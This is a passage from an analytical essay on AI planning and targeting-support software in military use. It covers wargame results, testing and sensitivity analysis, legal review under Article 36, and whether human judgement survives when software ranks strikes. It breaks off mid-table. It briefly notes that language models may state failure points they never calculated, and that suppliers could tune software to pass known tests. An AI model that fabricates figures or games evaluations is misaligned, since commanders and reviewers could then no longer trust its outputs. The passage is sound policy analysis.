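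A single adjustment to the algorithm in one company's program would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. So about a fifth of the program's recommendations depended on one choice its programmers had made in a two-week sprint, and the test exposed that choice. But the higher figure is an estimate, and a correction that fixes known errors may do less well on new problems.

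In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software had produced ten in about eight seconds, but that some of the software's plans would not work. The mistakes were subtle, such as not allowing for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of an Air Force press release a few days earlier.

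Even the speed-up depends on how it is measured. Claude's figures give a 400-fold difference per plan, while Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that recommendations came sixteen times faster.

DASH 3, held in September, required complete courses of action for problems that included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that seven teams took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The programs took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. According to Ohlund, 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid. The figure for people's plans was 48 per cent.

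### What did "viable" mean?

The result of 97 against 48 per cent is impressive, but the official account doesn't define "viable" or say how many plans were judged, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which came from software. A plan might be rejected because an aircraft would run out of fuel, which anyone can check, or because a senior officer preferred a different approach.

Ohlund gave caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. People and programs received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of each weapon's chance of defeating a target. The people had an hour, were deliberately put under stress and faced problems outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with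 the best program had cleaned up all the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could read them.

If the judges checked plans against the briefing, a program that reads spreadsheets perfectly could score close to 100 per cent even if the spreadsheets were wrong. The experiment would then have tested whether plans fit the design assumptions supplied, and an incorrect hit rate in the briefing would have gone unnoticed. This is still useful to test, since Ohlund said people often forgot or misremembered the numbers. But the results would show little about how the plans would do against a real enemy.

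The figures also compare the best program with typical people. If six equally good programs each produced a valid plan 80 per cent of the time, and judges looked at 20 plans from each, the top scorer would reach 90 per cent or more about three times in four by luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole gap between 48 and 97 per cent, but it probably makes the gap look larger than it is. It would be fairer to choose the best program on one set of problems, then compare it on another set with experienced planners who know the weapons involved. The comparison would also include people working with the program, because the Air Force intends people to make the final decision.

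Ohlund listed risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces among the factors in the programs' calculations. The simulation did not fully include weather, so staff manually announced events such as airfield closures. DefenseScoop reported that battle managers consider risk to civilians when they choose a weapon, and the briefings may have contained rules that protect civilians. But none of the published results of the three experiments include a measure of expected civilian harm. Two plans that destroy the same target could both count as viable even if one would kill many more civilians.

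The latest DASH comes somewhat closer to testing value choices. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes scenarios in which the rules for using force change during the battle, and Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards problems with trade-offs and no perfect answer. The account gives no accuracy figures. The squadron's veterans, with more than 50 years' combined experience, wrote the scenarios. This makes the scenarios more realistic than a computer game, but any belief the veterans all share will be in both the test and their feedback to programmers.

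### A language model in planning exercises

In the 2024–25 academic year, the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model tool for four of its five planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a teacher at the college and a graduate, uses student surveys and the supplier's usage data to describe what happened.

Students used the tool mostly in mission analysis, at the start of planning. Fewer used it later, though those who did reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that these users may have been the ones who got good at it. Students also used the tool more when they worked outside their own field. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to consult it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the final exercise, where many students worked in their own specialities, they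 often found its answers redundant.

This pattern is understandable, but it is a problem for anyone relying on users to catch hidden assumptions. During mission analysis, a staff decides what to take for granted. An artillery expert who finds the tool's artillery advice redundant has at least checked it, but an officer in an unfamiliar job is the least likely to notice a wrong fuel estimate.

Chapa and Cantu recommend preparing requests in advance and requiring teams to use the model at fixed points in the process, including to test assumptions. They didn't measure whether the tool improved the plans, so the trial cannot show whether these checkpoints would help. Students often asked each other instead of the model, which Chapa and Cantu treat as an obstacle to adoption. Asking a colleague may also have been a good way to find mistakes, if that colleague had driven the road being discussed.

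### Changing the numbers to see what happens

Sensitivity analysis can find choices that an ordinary test misses if the tester changes more than one number at a time. In the two-plan example, a plan loses w points for each friendly unit destroyed and c points for each civilian death. Plan B wins whenever w + 18c is more than 20. Plan A wins with the original settings, w = 10 and c = 0. It still wins if the tester raises only w to 15 or only c to 0.4, but with both changes, plan B wins by 29.2 points to 27.

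A real program has too many numbers for anyone to try every combination. Twenty numbers with three possible values each give about 3.5 billion combinations. Testers can sample combinations at random, or have a computer search for the smallest change that reverses the recommendation. The search is probably more useful to a commander, who can then ask whether a change that small is plausible.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) shows how this method can help and how it can mislead. The paper simulates a person and an AI system judging together whether an attack is proportionate. The simulation starts with a lawful balance between military advantage and civilian harm, but the balance proves fragile. When uncertainty about the surroundings is high, military advantage falls sharply, partly because the model's formula ties it to authority. The modellers chose that formula,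 so the result partly reflects their own design assumption. Varying only the uncertainty could not show how much of the fall came from that assumption.

The same method works on software whose inner workings only the company can see. Suppose the northern road saves a convoy an hour but runs through a village, and the convoy could draw fire onto it. A tester gives the program the same problem repeatedly, raising the number of expected deaths in the village each time. If the program switches to the southern road at four deaths, it is treating each death as worth 15 minutes. If it never switches, deaths in the village have no weight in its choice. A language model's answers vary, so the tester has to repeat and reword each request many times, but can still find the point at which most answers change. A test like this would also have caught the setting that did nothing in Vidra and colleagues'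 program.

If the software omits a village's water supply and the tester doesn't think of it either, nobody will vary the estimated number of deaths from a broken water main.

### Rival models and failure points

Some assumptions are built into the equations, so changing the numbers will not expose them. A staff can instead run the same battle under Lanchester's square law and his linear law, or with two enemy templates written by different people. If both runs produce the same recommendation, the choice of model matters less.

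In the Hill 500 example, one template put the enemy's battery on the reverse slope nine times in ten, but the true figure was three in ten. If p is the chance that the battery is on the slope, the valley attack succeeds 40 + 40p per cent of the time and the attack along Route 1 succeeds 80 − 40p per cent of the time. The valley is the better choice when p is more than one half. An officer with templates for both figures would learn that the decision depends on whether the battery is on the slope, and could send a drone to look. If there is no time for that, the valley has the better worst case, with a 52 per cent chance of success against 44 per cent for Route 1.

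Competing models can agree and still be wrong if they all leave out the same effect. American nuclear planners, for example, could have compared several blast models without learning anything about fire. Comparing models is more useful if the second model comes from people who have different training and data and are told to look for effects the first one leaves out.

A headquarters can also require every plan to include the conditions under which another option would be better. The convoy would then be advised to take the northern road unless the trucks average less than about 27 kilometres an hour, because below that speed the southern road has the lower total. A driver who has seen the mud can correct that advice if the trucks are likely to be slower.

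Asking a program for several plans achieves little if they all rest on the same assumption. For example, three hundred plans for attacking through a valley may all depend on one guess about where a battery is. It is better to ask for the best plan if the battery is on the slope and the best plan if it is in the woods. A language model can give a convincing figure for the point at which each plan would fail without having calculated it, so a separate program or a person should check the number.

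### Keeping a record of assumptions

Marine planners already analyse their assumptions as a staff task, but the software's assumptions need a record too. For the convoy program, part of it might look like this:

| Item | Setting | Kind | Set by | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck speed on the northern road | 30 km/h | Design assumption | Engineers, after a test drive in June | It has rained for a day |
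| One percentage point of risk | Worth 1 hour | Value choice | The developer, as a default | A new commander or mission begins |
| Danger to the village | Not counted | Both | Nobody | Before any use |

The last row is the hardest to write because someone has to notice what is missing. A lawyer or a local guide may notice it sooner than the programmer.

The record has to be connected to the software, unlike the analyst's note about the Minab school. The program could refuse to use an entry past its check date, or at least print the date beside the recommendation. But if half the entries expire in the first week of a war, staff will renew them all with one click, and the dates will be meaningless. It makes more sense to set short check periods only for the entries that sensitivity analysis has shown can reverse a decision.

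Nobody can list every leaning of a language model, so the record can instead include the results of tests such as the village test, along with the model version and the wording of the requests.

### Who should take part in the design?

Batya Friedman and other American researchers developed value-sensitive design in the 1990s to settle such questions before anyone writes the code. Designers identify who the system will affect, including people who will never use it. They ask those people what matters to them, then study which technical choices support or harm those things.

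During DASH, developers sat next to battle managers, who told them what was wrong with the programs, and DefenseScoop reports that the tools improved as a result. Users are good at noticing an unreadable screen or a missing aircraft, but a battle manager may have no authority to decide how many civilian deaths a target is worth. That decision belongs to commanders and, above them, to governments, so they should set or at least approve the software's weights and limits.

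Lawyers can help by asking early what the software must be able to show. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) notes that proponents promise better compliance with the law of war. A program that never estimates civilian harm cannot help anyone comply with the rule of proportionality, and adding the estimate after delivery may require rebuilding the database.

Involving the people who live where a war may be fought is harder. An army can't survey a town it may attack next month, and many people would refuse, with good reason, to say how many of their neighbours' deaths are acceptable. Displaced people, aid workers and municipal engineers can still correct design assumptions, because they know which bridge carries the food and where families shelter. An army can ask them about towns in general, years ahead, without revealing a plan. Their answers would improve the facts in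 the software, but consulting them would not mean that anyone had consented to its value choices.

### Does legal review cover planning software?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already requires one kind of check before use. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances.

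More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but in 2019 fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out such reviews, according to figures in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026). The United States and Israel have not joined but carry out reviews anyway, the United States as a matter of policy.

Whether the article covers decision support depends mainly on how "means" is defined. A common definition includes equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan concludes that Israel's Lavender qualifies because it helps people choose targets, even though people make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify.

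Planning software falls on both sides of this line. A program that only routes supply convoys would probably not be reviewed, but one that proposes which bridge to bomb before the battalion crosses the river should be. The same product may do both. If software identifies targets and fires without interruption, as Israel's Iron Dome air defence does, Buchan treats the whole system as a weapon.

The United States has a narrower rule, which requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army regulation defines a weapon system as including only parts that directly cause injury or damage, so a program that recommends a target could fall outside the rule.

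Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), prefer to base reviews on what a system does, so lawyers should review any function the law regulates, whatever the product is called. This seems the better approach for planning software, because a developer cannot avoid review by labelling a targeting tool an "assistant". It would also create a lot of work, so an army would need to start with the functions that affect who may be attacked.

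Buchan explains that Article 36 requires reviewers to assess only whether using a system would be lawful, not whether it is ethical or how well it works. A score that counts 18 civilian deaths as equal to one lost vehicle might therefore pass, as long as someone still judges each attack properly. Reviewers can, however, attach conditions. In Buchan's example, an armed robot vehicle distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather, so the reviewer gives commanders a checklist of when to use it. A planning program could come with a similar condition, such as a ban on using an open-country template in a city.

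### When does an update need a new review?

States and lawyers disagree about how large a change to a system must be to require another review. Under Britain's rule, as Buchan quotes it, any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review. Buchan would require one only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but letting defensive cyber software pursue attackers into their own networks would. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their life.

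In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano borrow a test from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of international law in cyberspace. Under this test, "significant changes" need a review, but "minor changes" that don't alter operational effects do not. Vestner and Borgesano admit the boundary is hard to define in practice.

In planning software, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on plans. Raising a ceiling on civilian deaths from 10 to 20 alters one number but could change hundreds of plans, while rewriting the entire map display could change none. The way the software is used may also change without any new code, as when a headquarters starts approving targets in blocks of twenty. The British rule handles this last case best because it mentions use.

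The army could decide which updates need legal review by checking how they change the software's plans. It could run the same several hundred practice problems after every update, and ask its lawyers to review the update if the software began to choose different targets, accept more expected civilian deaths or ignore a limit. Other updates could then go ahead quickly. The army would have to hide some of the problems from the supplier, who might otherwise adjust the software until it passed them.

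The Department of War's 30-day target for new commercial models would strain even this arrangement. In May 2026, an Air Force experiment called MASH linked programs from three companies to identify things on the map, match forces to them and draft courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reports that the Air Force wants to replace such programs as better ones appear.

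Using interchangeable programs for each step reduces dependence on a single supplier, but it multiplies the combinations to test. With three steps and four alternatives for each, there are 64 possible chains, and updating one program affects 16 of them. Errors also accumulate. If each program is right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the whole chain is right only 73 per cent of the time.

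### Secrecy, suppliers and wars that never happened

The companies in DASH 2 stayed anonymous at the Air Force's request and kept the rights to their software. These terms probably encouraged them to take part, but also prevent outsiders from connecting the 70 per cent result with any product an army might buy.

The International Committee of the Red Cross states in its 2006 guide that a buyer must do its own legal review and can't simply rely on an evaluation by the manufacturer or another state. Yet the supplier may hold most of the performance data, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary rights can stop companies from sharing what reviewers need. The buyer has the most power to change this before it signs the contract, when it can still demand access to test results, weights and update notes.

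States usually keep the reviews secret too. They can still publish how they conduct them, and fourteen states discussed this at a 2015 forum described in the UK Government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016). Independent reviewers with security clearance could check individual systems without making the results public.

Even with better access, testers would not know the right answer for a war that nobody has fought. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that the battlefield has become a testing ground. Even combat gives slow and unclear results, since an army sees how its chosen plan turned out but never learns how the rejected ones would have done. It would also need about 25 attacks like the one at Hill 500 to tell with reasonable confidence whether the true success rate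 was 76 or 52 per cent, and the enemy would change its habits long before then.

In peacetime, armies can measure individual factors such as truck speeds, hit rates and how often a program mistakes an ambulance for an army truck. Large field exercises can also test some whole plans against a live opponent, as long as the officers playing the enemy are free to depart from the template the software uses.

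## Does human judgement remain when operators leave the decision?

Headquarters staff who have thoroughly tested their planning software and approved its weights may wonder why an officer still has to pick the plan. If the top-ranked plan automatically became the order, some writers would say that human judgement was still present because people exercised it when they set the weights and limits. Others would say that a person can judge an attack only by looking at that particular attack. Part of this disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one.

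### Three questions about one number

The convoy program treats a percentage point of risk as worth one hour. Someone set that number, so the program partly reflects a human choice. But this doesn't show that anyone has judged tonight's convoy, which would require attention to tonight's road and the people on it. Even someone who studies the convoy closely may have no authority to put its drivers at risk.

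| Who set the rate, and when | Does the software carry a human choice? | Did that person judge this convoy? | Did that person have the authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, two years ago, as a default | Yes | No | No |
| A general, in the spring, for all convoys | Yes | No | Yes |
| A contractor's engineer, tonight, after reading the road reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| The battalion commander, tonight, after reading the same reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |

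Every row has a yes in the first column, so the fact that people built the software does little to show that human judgement remains in the decision. For a language model, even that yes is doubtful, because the model may favour fast plans without anyone having chosen that.

The general's row is the difficult one. The general judged a whole class of convoys, and it is hard to know when a judgement about a class still covers a case that the person making it never pictured. Armies depend on such judgements, and rules of engagement, the standing orders on when troops may use force, contain many of them.

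### A bridge that carries water

An invented case can test the different answers. An army is defending a river town. In spring, its general approves a planning program that searches for the strike that would delay the enemy longest with at most 10 expected civilian deaths. By autumn, headquarters staff trust the program enough to let its top-ranked plan go straight to a missile battery unless somebody intervenes.

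At seven one evening, the program schedules a strike on the town's bridge for two in the morning. The strike would delay an approaching brigade by twelve hours, while cratering a road further east would delay it by five. The program's estimate is one civilian death, because its traffic figures, which come from mobile phones, show an almost empty bridge at that hour.

Two days earlier, a power cut stopped the water pumps on the east bank. The 8,000 residents now carry their drinking water across the bridge, mostly at night, when there is less shelling. Their phones are dead, so they are missing from the traffic figures. An aid worker has radioed all this to a liaison officer at the headquarters, but the program has no field for it.

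The general had the authority to set the ceiling, and the program estimates that it is well within that limit. Nobody has yet considered whether seven extra hours of delay justify the loss of the town's water.

### Judgement at the design stage

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argued for human judgement at the design stage in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He thinks a last-minute human veto becomes less reliable as the stakes rise, so the usual rule that higher stakes call for a human in the loop is mostly wrong. Someone managing traffic can see a mistake and reverse it, but in combat there is little time, the information is poor and a strike can't be undone.

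In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and little else is known. Soldiers or a drone then spot a white van, which may be harmless or may carry explosives. They have to judge it by contextual cues, such as how it moves, the time of day, how near it is to known threats and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Santoro disputes the argument, often made, that only a human on the spot can read such cues. If the cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, Santoro argues, a developer can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which Santoro considers a poor basis for a decision to kill.

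Either way, someone must decide how to weigh missed threats against harm to innocent people. An error-cost threshold expresses that balance as a number. Santoro thinks this decision belongs in doctrine, rules of engagement and a legal and political process. Soldiers deciding individually would apply different balances to the same van.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a town has 200 white vans, one of them dangerous, and the cues flag the dangerous van 90 per cent of the time and each harmless van 5 per cent of the time. On average they flag 0.9 dangerous vans and about 10 harmless ones, so a flagged van has only about an 8 per cent chance of being the dangerous one. In a village with 20 white vans, one of them dangerous, the same cues would make that chance about 49 per cent. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint is unlikely to work this out, but a program can do it instantly if its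 designers made it account for the number of vans.

The argument's weak step is its claim that a useful cue must be systematic. A soldier may recognise the driver as the baker and know that the baker's usual road closed this morning. That is an excellent reason not to shoot, although it may never come up again and no training set would contain it. This objection is weaker than it was a few years ago because newer models can reason about a single fact, but they still have to be given that fact.

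Santoro also replies to the objection that every battle is too novel for a model to learn from. He asks why one overloaded person would do better in a situation that defeats a model trained on extensive operational data. That is a fair question if both must answer at once, but a puzzled person can also hold fire and ask somebody, and being puzzled is useful when the situation really is new. Designers can tell software to stop when its inputs look unfamiliar, but the inputs at the bridge look normal, because the peacetime phone data showed it empty at two in the morning.

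He wants to keep people involved, but in his scheme operators stop approving single targets and watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as strikes drifting away from the expected pattern. An operator in this role might notice that every phone on the east bank had gone silent, but one more strike with one expected death would not stand out.

Santoro's argument gives no reason to ignore the liaison officer. Santoro rejects overrides by people who are under extreme time pressure and have no more information than the system. At the bridge, the officer has seven hours and a fact that the program lacks. The argument is strongest for a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile, and much weaker for a planning staff. It also covers only value choices that somebody made. The general set a ceiling on deaths from the strike but never decided how to weigh delay against drinking water.

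### Commander's intent as constraints and weights

A design-stage choice could be much more recent than the general's ceiling. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026), both at the US National Defense University, propose building each commander's intent into the software before an operation starts. They agree with Santoro that final approval is a weak safeguard, but their main reason is that it comes too late. By then the software has positioned forces and ranked the targets, so the human chooses from what is left. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the speed that makes the software attractive.

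Annett and Giordano's system would translate the commander's authority into constraints, weights and rules for when control should tighten or loosen. They describe it with an analogy from signal processing. A system's behaviour, A(ƒ), combines components that change slowly, such as commander's intent and policy limits, with components that change fast, such as reactions to local surprises. A weighting function, W(ƒ), sets how strongly each component counts, and applying it to A(ƒ) gives what the system actually does, S(ƒ). For example, if W were 1 for slow components and 0.2 for fast ones, the commander's long-term aims would keep their full influence and a sudden opportunity would keep a fifth of its own. They are also working on fuzzy logic, a mathematics of degrees, so that control can shift gradually between person and machine.

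The article doesn't test the idea or give an example of an actual order turned into a W. The analogy also has a problem, because how fast something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. The loss of the town's water is a sudden local change, so a filter designed to keep plans steady might damp it. Annett and Giordano allow the context to amplify fast components instead, but this would help only if someone had already listed broken pumps as a context that calls for it.

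It is also odd to turn intent into fixed limits, because commanders write it partly for when the plan no longer fits. Suppose the general's intent was "delay the brigade until Thursday so that the town can hold out". A lieutenant who heard about the pumps would see that destroying the bridge might defeat the purpose of the delay. An engineer who reduces the intent to a formula that maximises hours of delay leaves that purpose out.

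A language model might do better here, because an integrator could give it the general's whole sentence along with the aid worker's message, and it could well detect the conflict between them. It would still have to decide how much thirst would justify how much delay, which the general's sentence doesn't specify.

The proposal improves on a developer's default because the operation's own commander would set the weights for it, perhaps a day before the strike. The right person would then have judged something close to the actual case. But weights set before the pumps failed would still not account for the water.

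### Advance directives

Other proposals allow decisions to be made in advance, but only under certain conditions. A 2025 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology* distinguishes "will-extending" systems from "will-offloading" ones. By these terms, a commander who has decided to destroy the bridge and lets software choose the minute is using the software to extend that decision. If the software chooses whether to destroy the bridge or the road, the commander has handed over the decision itself.

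In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) describes what a proper decision in advance might require. A commander would write an "advance control directive" before sending out autonomous systems, just as patients write advance care directives to record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Devitt is writing about weapons and other autonomous vehicles, but the method can easily be applied to a program that turns plans into orders.

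People can't speed up careful moral reasoning, so those with the authority to decide should do so before the pressure starts, with experts present. Soldiers can drill some ethical reactions, such as giving first aid to a wounded comrade, until they are quick, but weighing an unfamiliar choice takes time.

They also need to know the system well. Devitt would have them work with it in development, simulations, exercises and trials, at a speed people can follow. Simulations would slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds, so that people could examine each decision, and speed up an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. For a swarm, testers would run many versions and show people how the results vary. Preparing people this way is much more demanding than having a general sign off a ceiling.

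The medical comparison has an important limit, because patients decide about their own bodies and the general decides for 8,000 people who did not consent. Medicine also has a way to handle situations the patient did not foresee. A patient who refused a ventilator in advance, imagining a permanent coma, may arrive with pneumonia that would clear up in a week. Relatives and doctors can then ask what the patient meant. Software that sends its own orders needs someone to ask the same about the general's instructions.

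Devitt mentions the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that does hand control back to people. It crosses the ocean by itself, but people operate it remotely when it needs to avoid a collision or when another situation calls for oversight. This works partly because sensors can detect another ship, whereas nothing on the planning program's map shows that the bridge has become the town's water supply.

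A good directive for the bridge would therefore list the facts it depends on, including that the pumps work, and would lapse if any of them changed, returning the decision to the general. Devitt holds people morally responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee, so a directive can't extend someone's judgement to a situation that nobody imagined. Setting the limits and prohibitions would be most of the work in practice, and the chapter leaves that to whoever writes each directive.

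### Legal judgement about a particular attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets a firmer limit on deciding in advance. Its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which comments on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, states that humans must make the legal determinations in war, including whether a person or object is a lawful target and whether an attack is proportionate. Commanders may use software to inform these decisions, and it can help them assess the information available from all sources, as they are obliged to do. But the ICRC thinks that relying on a single program's output would probably not meet this obligation.

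Proportionality is the hardest of these determinations to make early. It works more like a ban on dangerous driving than a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, which anyone can apply in the same way. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage, and no treaty gives a figure for what counts as excessive.

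A ceiling on deaths measures only one side of that comparison. Suppose destroying the bridge would probably kill six people. If friendly reinforcements are due tomorrow at noon, twelve hours of delay could save the town, and a commander might reasonably find the harm proportionate. If they arrived this afternoon, the delay is worth much less and the same six deaths may be excessive. Both strikes are within the general's ceiling of 10. Many lawyers would also count later harm that a commander could foresee, which here includes thirst and disease on the east bank.

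A delay between approval and attack doesn't by itself rule out a proper judgement. Artillery officers plan barrages hours ahead, and a commander who approved the bridge strike at seven would be judging an attack seven hours away. In 2023, seven states including the United States, Britain and Australia proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons that would have commanders consider which civilians are likely to be in the area while the weapon operates. Some lawyers accept that a commander can judge proportionality before activating such a weapon, within narrow limits, but they have not agreed how far in advance.

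Some lawyers also think developers could program a weapon with a cautious ceiling on civilian harm, which commanders could adjust. This could prevent some unlawful strikes. If the ceiling is low enough, any strike that stays below it will nearly always be proportionate, at least when the target is important. The general's ceiling is too high for this to hold, and it applies to every target regardless of the military advantage.

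Leaving the matter to judgement has a real drawback. A defender of Santoro could answer that five commanders would reach five different conclusions about the bridge, while a program would at least be consistent. But a program that applies the ceiling consistently still isn't applying the legal test, because it doesn't take into account the advantage on the night.

The ICRC also asks militaries to preserve enough time for people to deliberate. It cites US Army guidance on "tactical patience", which means slowing down before a strike to reduce civilian casualties. The ICRC doesn't specify how much time is enough, but there is plenty at the bridge. Someone with the authority to order the strike therefore has to weigh the aid worker's message against the twelve hours, and may still decide to destroy the bridge.

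### Setting priorities

A lawful strike can still be the wrong choice. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that choosing what matters most is a commander's job and that analysis can't do it. Denzel is a U.S. Marine planner at U.S. Forces Japan, where his team used language models, mostly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet inside Maven, for months of real campaign planning.

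The team wanted a single description of the headquarters' purpose. The headquarters handles military readiness, relations with Japan, policy and diplomacy, often at the same time. The models quickly produced well-organised answers, but each one failed in a different place by putting one role above another. The planners took these failures as information about the mission itself and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and functions.

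Denzel worries about staffs that stop earlier. Language models tend to write balanced plans with evenly weighted objectives, which are easy to approve because nobody has had to give anything up. He has seen staffs treat a model's coherent recommendation as a decision. He writes that "priority is not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority," and suggests that staffs show commanders several framings and point out where each one fails.

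This is one planner's account, without a comparison group. His example also doesn't quite fit his thesis that a campaign needs a dominant purpose, because the commander in Japan declined to rank the three roles.

Denzel's central point still holds for the bridge. More data would show how many people cross each night, and a better model might predict how many would fall ill without water, but neither would determine whether the town's water matters more than seven hours. He goes too far when he adds that no weighting scheme can replace the act of setting priorities. If the general decides that the town's water comes before any delay and has an engineer enter that as a constraint, the engineer is carrying out the general's decision. Someone in command has to set the priority, but they can do so before the software runs, as long as they know what the choice is about.

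### When people and software shape each other

All of these positions depend on someone being able to tell which part of a decision came from a person. Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, doubts this is possible in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). She thinks lawyers picture an ideal decision-maker who is rational, unbiased and in control of a neutral tool, though real users are none of these things. Developers build their assumptions into the software, which then affects what users notice and trust. Greipl would therefore look for control throughout a system's life, from the decision to fund it to the review after its use.

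One of her examples is software that looks for threats in the way people walk. If the developers had no disabled people in their training data, the program may flag someone with an unusual gait. An officer who also finds that gait suspicious will agree, and neither the software nor the officer will correct the other.

Something similar could have happened at the bridge. In the spring, the headquarters bought phone data because it was cheap and arrived every hour. For months the estimates looked right, so staff stopped asking the liaison officer about the town. The general also came to see 10 deaths as a cautious ceiling, because the program's estimates were nearly always lower. When the program schedules the strike, it is not clear whether the judgement was the general's or the software's.

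Greipl is probably right that fixing one step, such as giving officers more time, would not be enough. But the general and the program aren't interchangeable just because they influence each other. The general can hear about the pumps, change the order and explain why. Her argument does weaken the idea that design-stage judgement is independent of the software. After two years with the program, the people who choose the next set of weights will have learned from it what a normal plan looks like. They could limit this influence a little by writing down their priorities before they see any of its rankings.

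### What does US Directive 3000.09 require?

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires that people who command or operate weapons with autonomous functions be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

People who cite the directive disagree about what it requires. Annett and Giordano take it to require human involvement whenever AI uses lethal force. Santoro points out that it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop for every decision. The text supports Santoro, because it sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

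The glossary doesn't define "appropriate levels", so the meaning has to be inferred from the other requirements. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or prompt for more input. Operators must have training and an interface they can understand. Most autonomous weapons that use lethal force also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

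Those officials check, among other things, whether the design allows human judgement in the "planning and employment processes" intended for the weapon. Judgement before the moment of firing can therefore count, which supports Santoro's reading. But the directive refers to the judgement of commanders and operators, so a weight that a contractor's engineer chose would not obviously satisfy it.

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover most planning software. It does cover functions such as cueing and prioritising targets when they are part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only the targets that an operator has selected. An officer who approves a list in blocks of twenty has arguably selected those targets, so the weapons that strike them would still count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. The directive might not cover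 a separate program that drafted the list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and replaced it with the current text in January 2023. A Department of Defense official called that revision "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and said the new version did not adequately address the ethical and legal risks.

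On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update. The memorandum never mentions human judgement. It calls for AI that is "steerable", meaning that people can shape its behaviour towards set objectives, and "controllable", meaning that they can monitor and correct it. Shaping and monitoring the software are close to the jobs that Santoro gives to designers and monitors, and people could do both without considering a particular attack.

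Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried about haste. In a letter of 12 June, he asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

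Congress may extend the phrase to planning. Bill text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) applies its section on levels of human judgement to AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, with some exemptions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar rules into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't explain what such judgement would involve. Under that wording, the general's approval in the spring might be enough for the bridge strike to go ahead, or someone might have to consider the aid worker's message before two in the morning.

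## What can the person who approves a plan still change?

A rule that someone must approve every plan protects people only if the approver can still change something important. By the time the approver sees a plan, software has usually dropped some of the underlying reports and discarded most of the alternatives. It may also have written the orders and started a countdown.

### From raw reports to the approval screen

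Suppose the battalion in the convoy example receives 600 reports during the day. That evening its commander has to approve a plan to get the ammunition to the front before a dawn attack. The table follows the plan through an invented but plausible program.

| Step | What the program does | What the commander sees | What the commander can't see |
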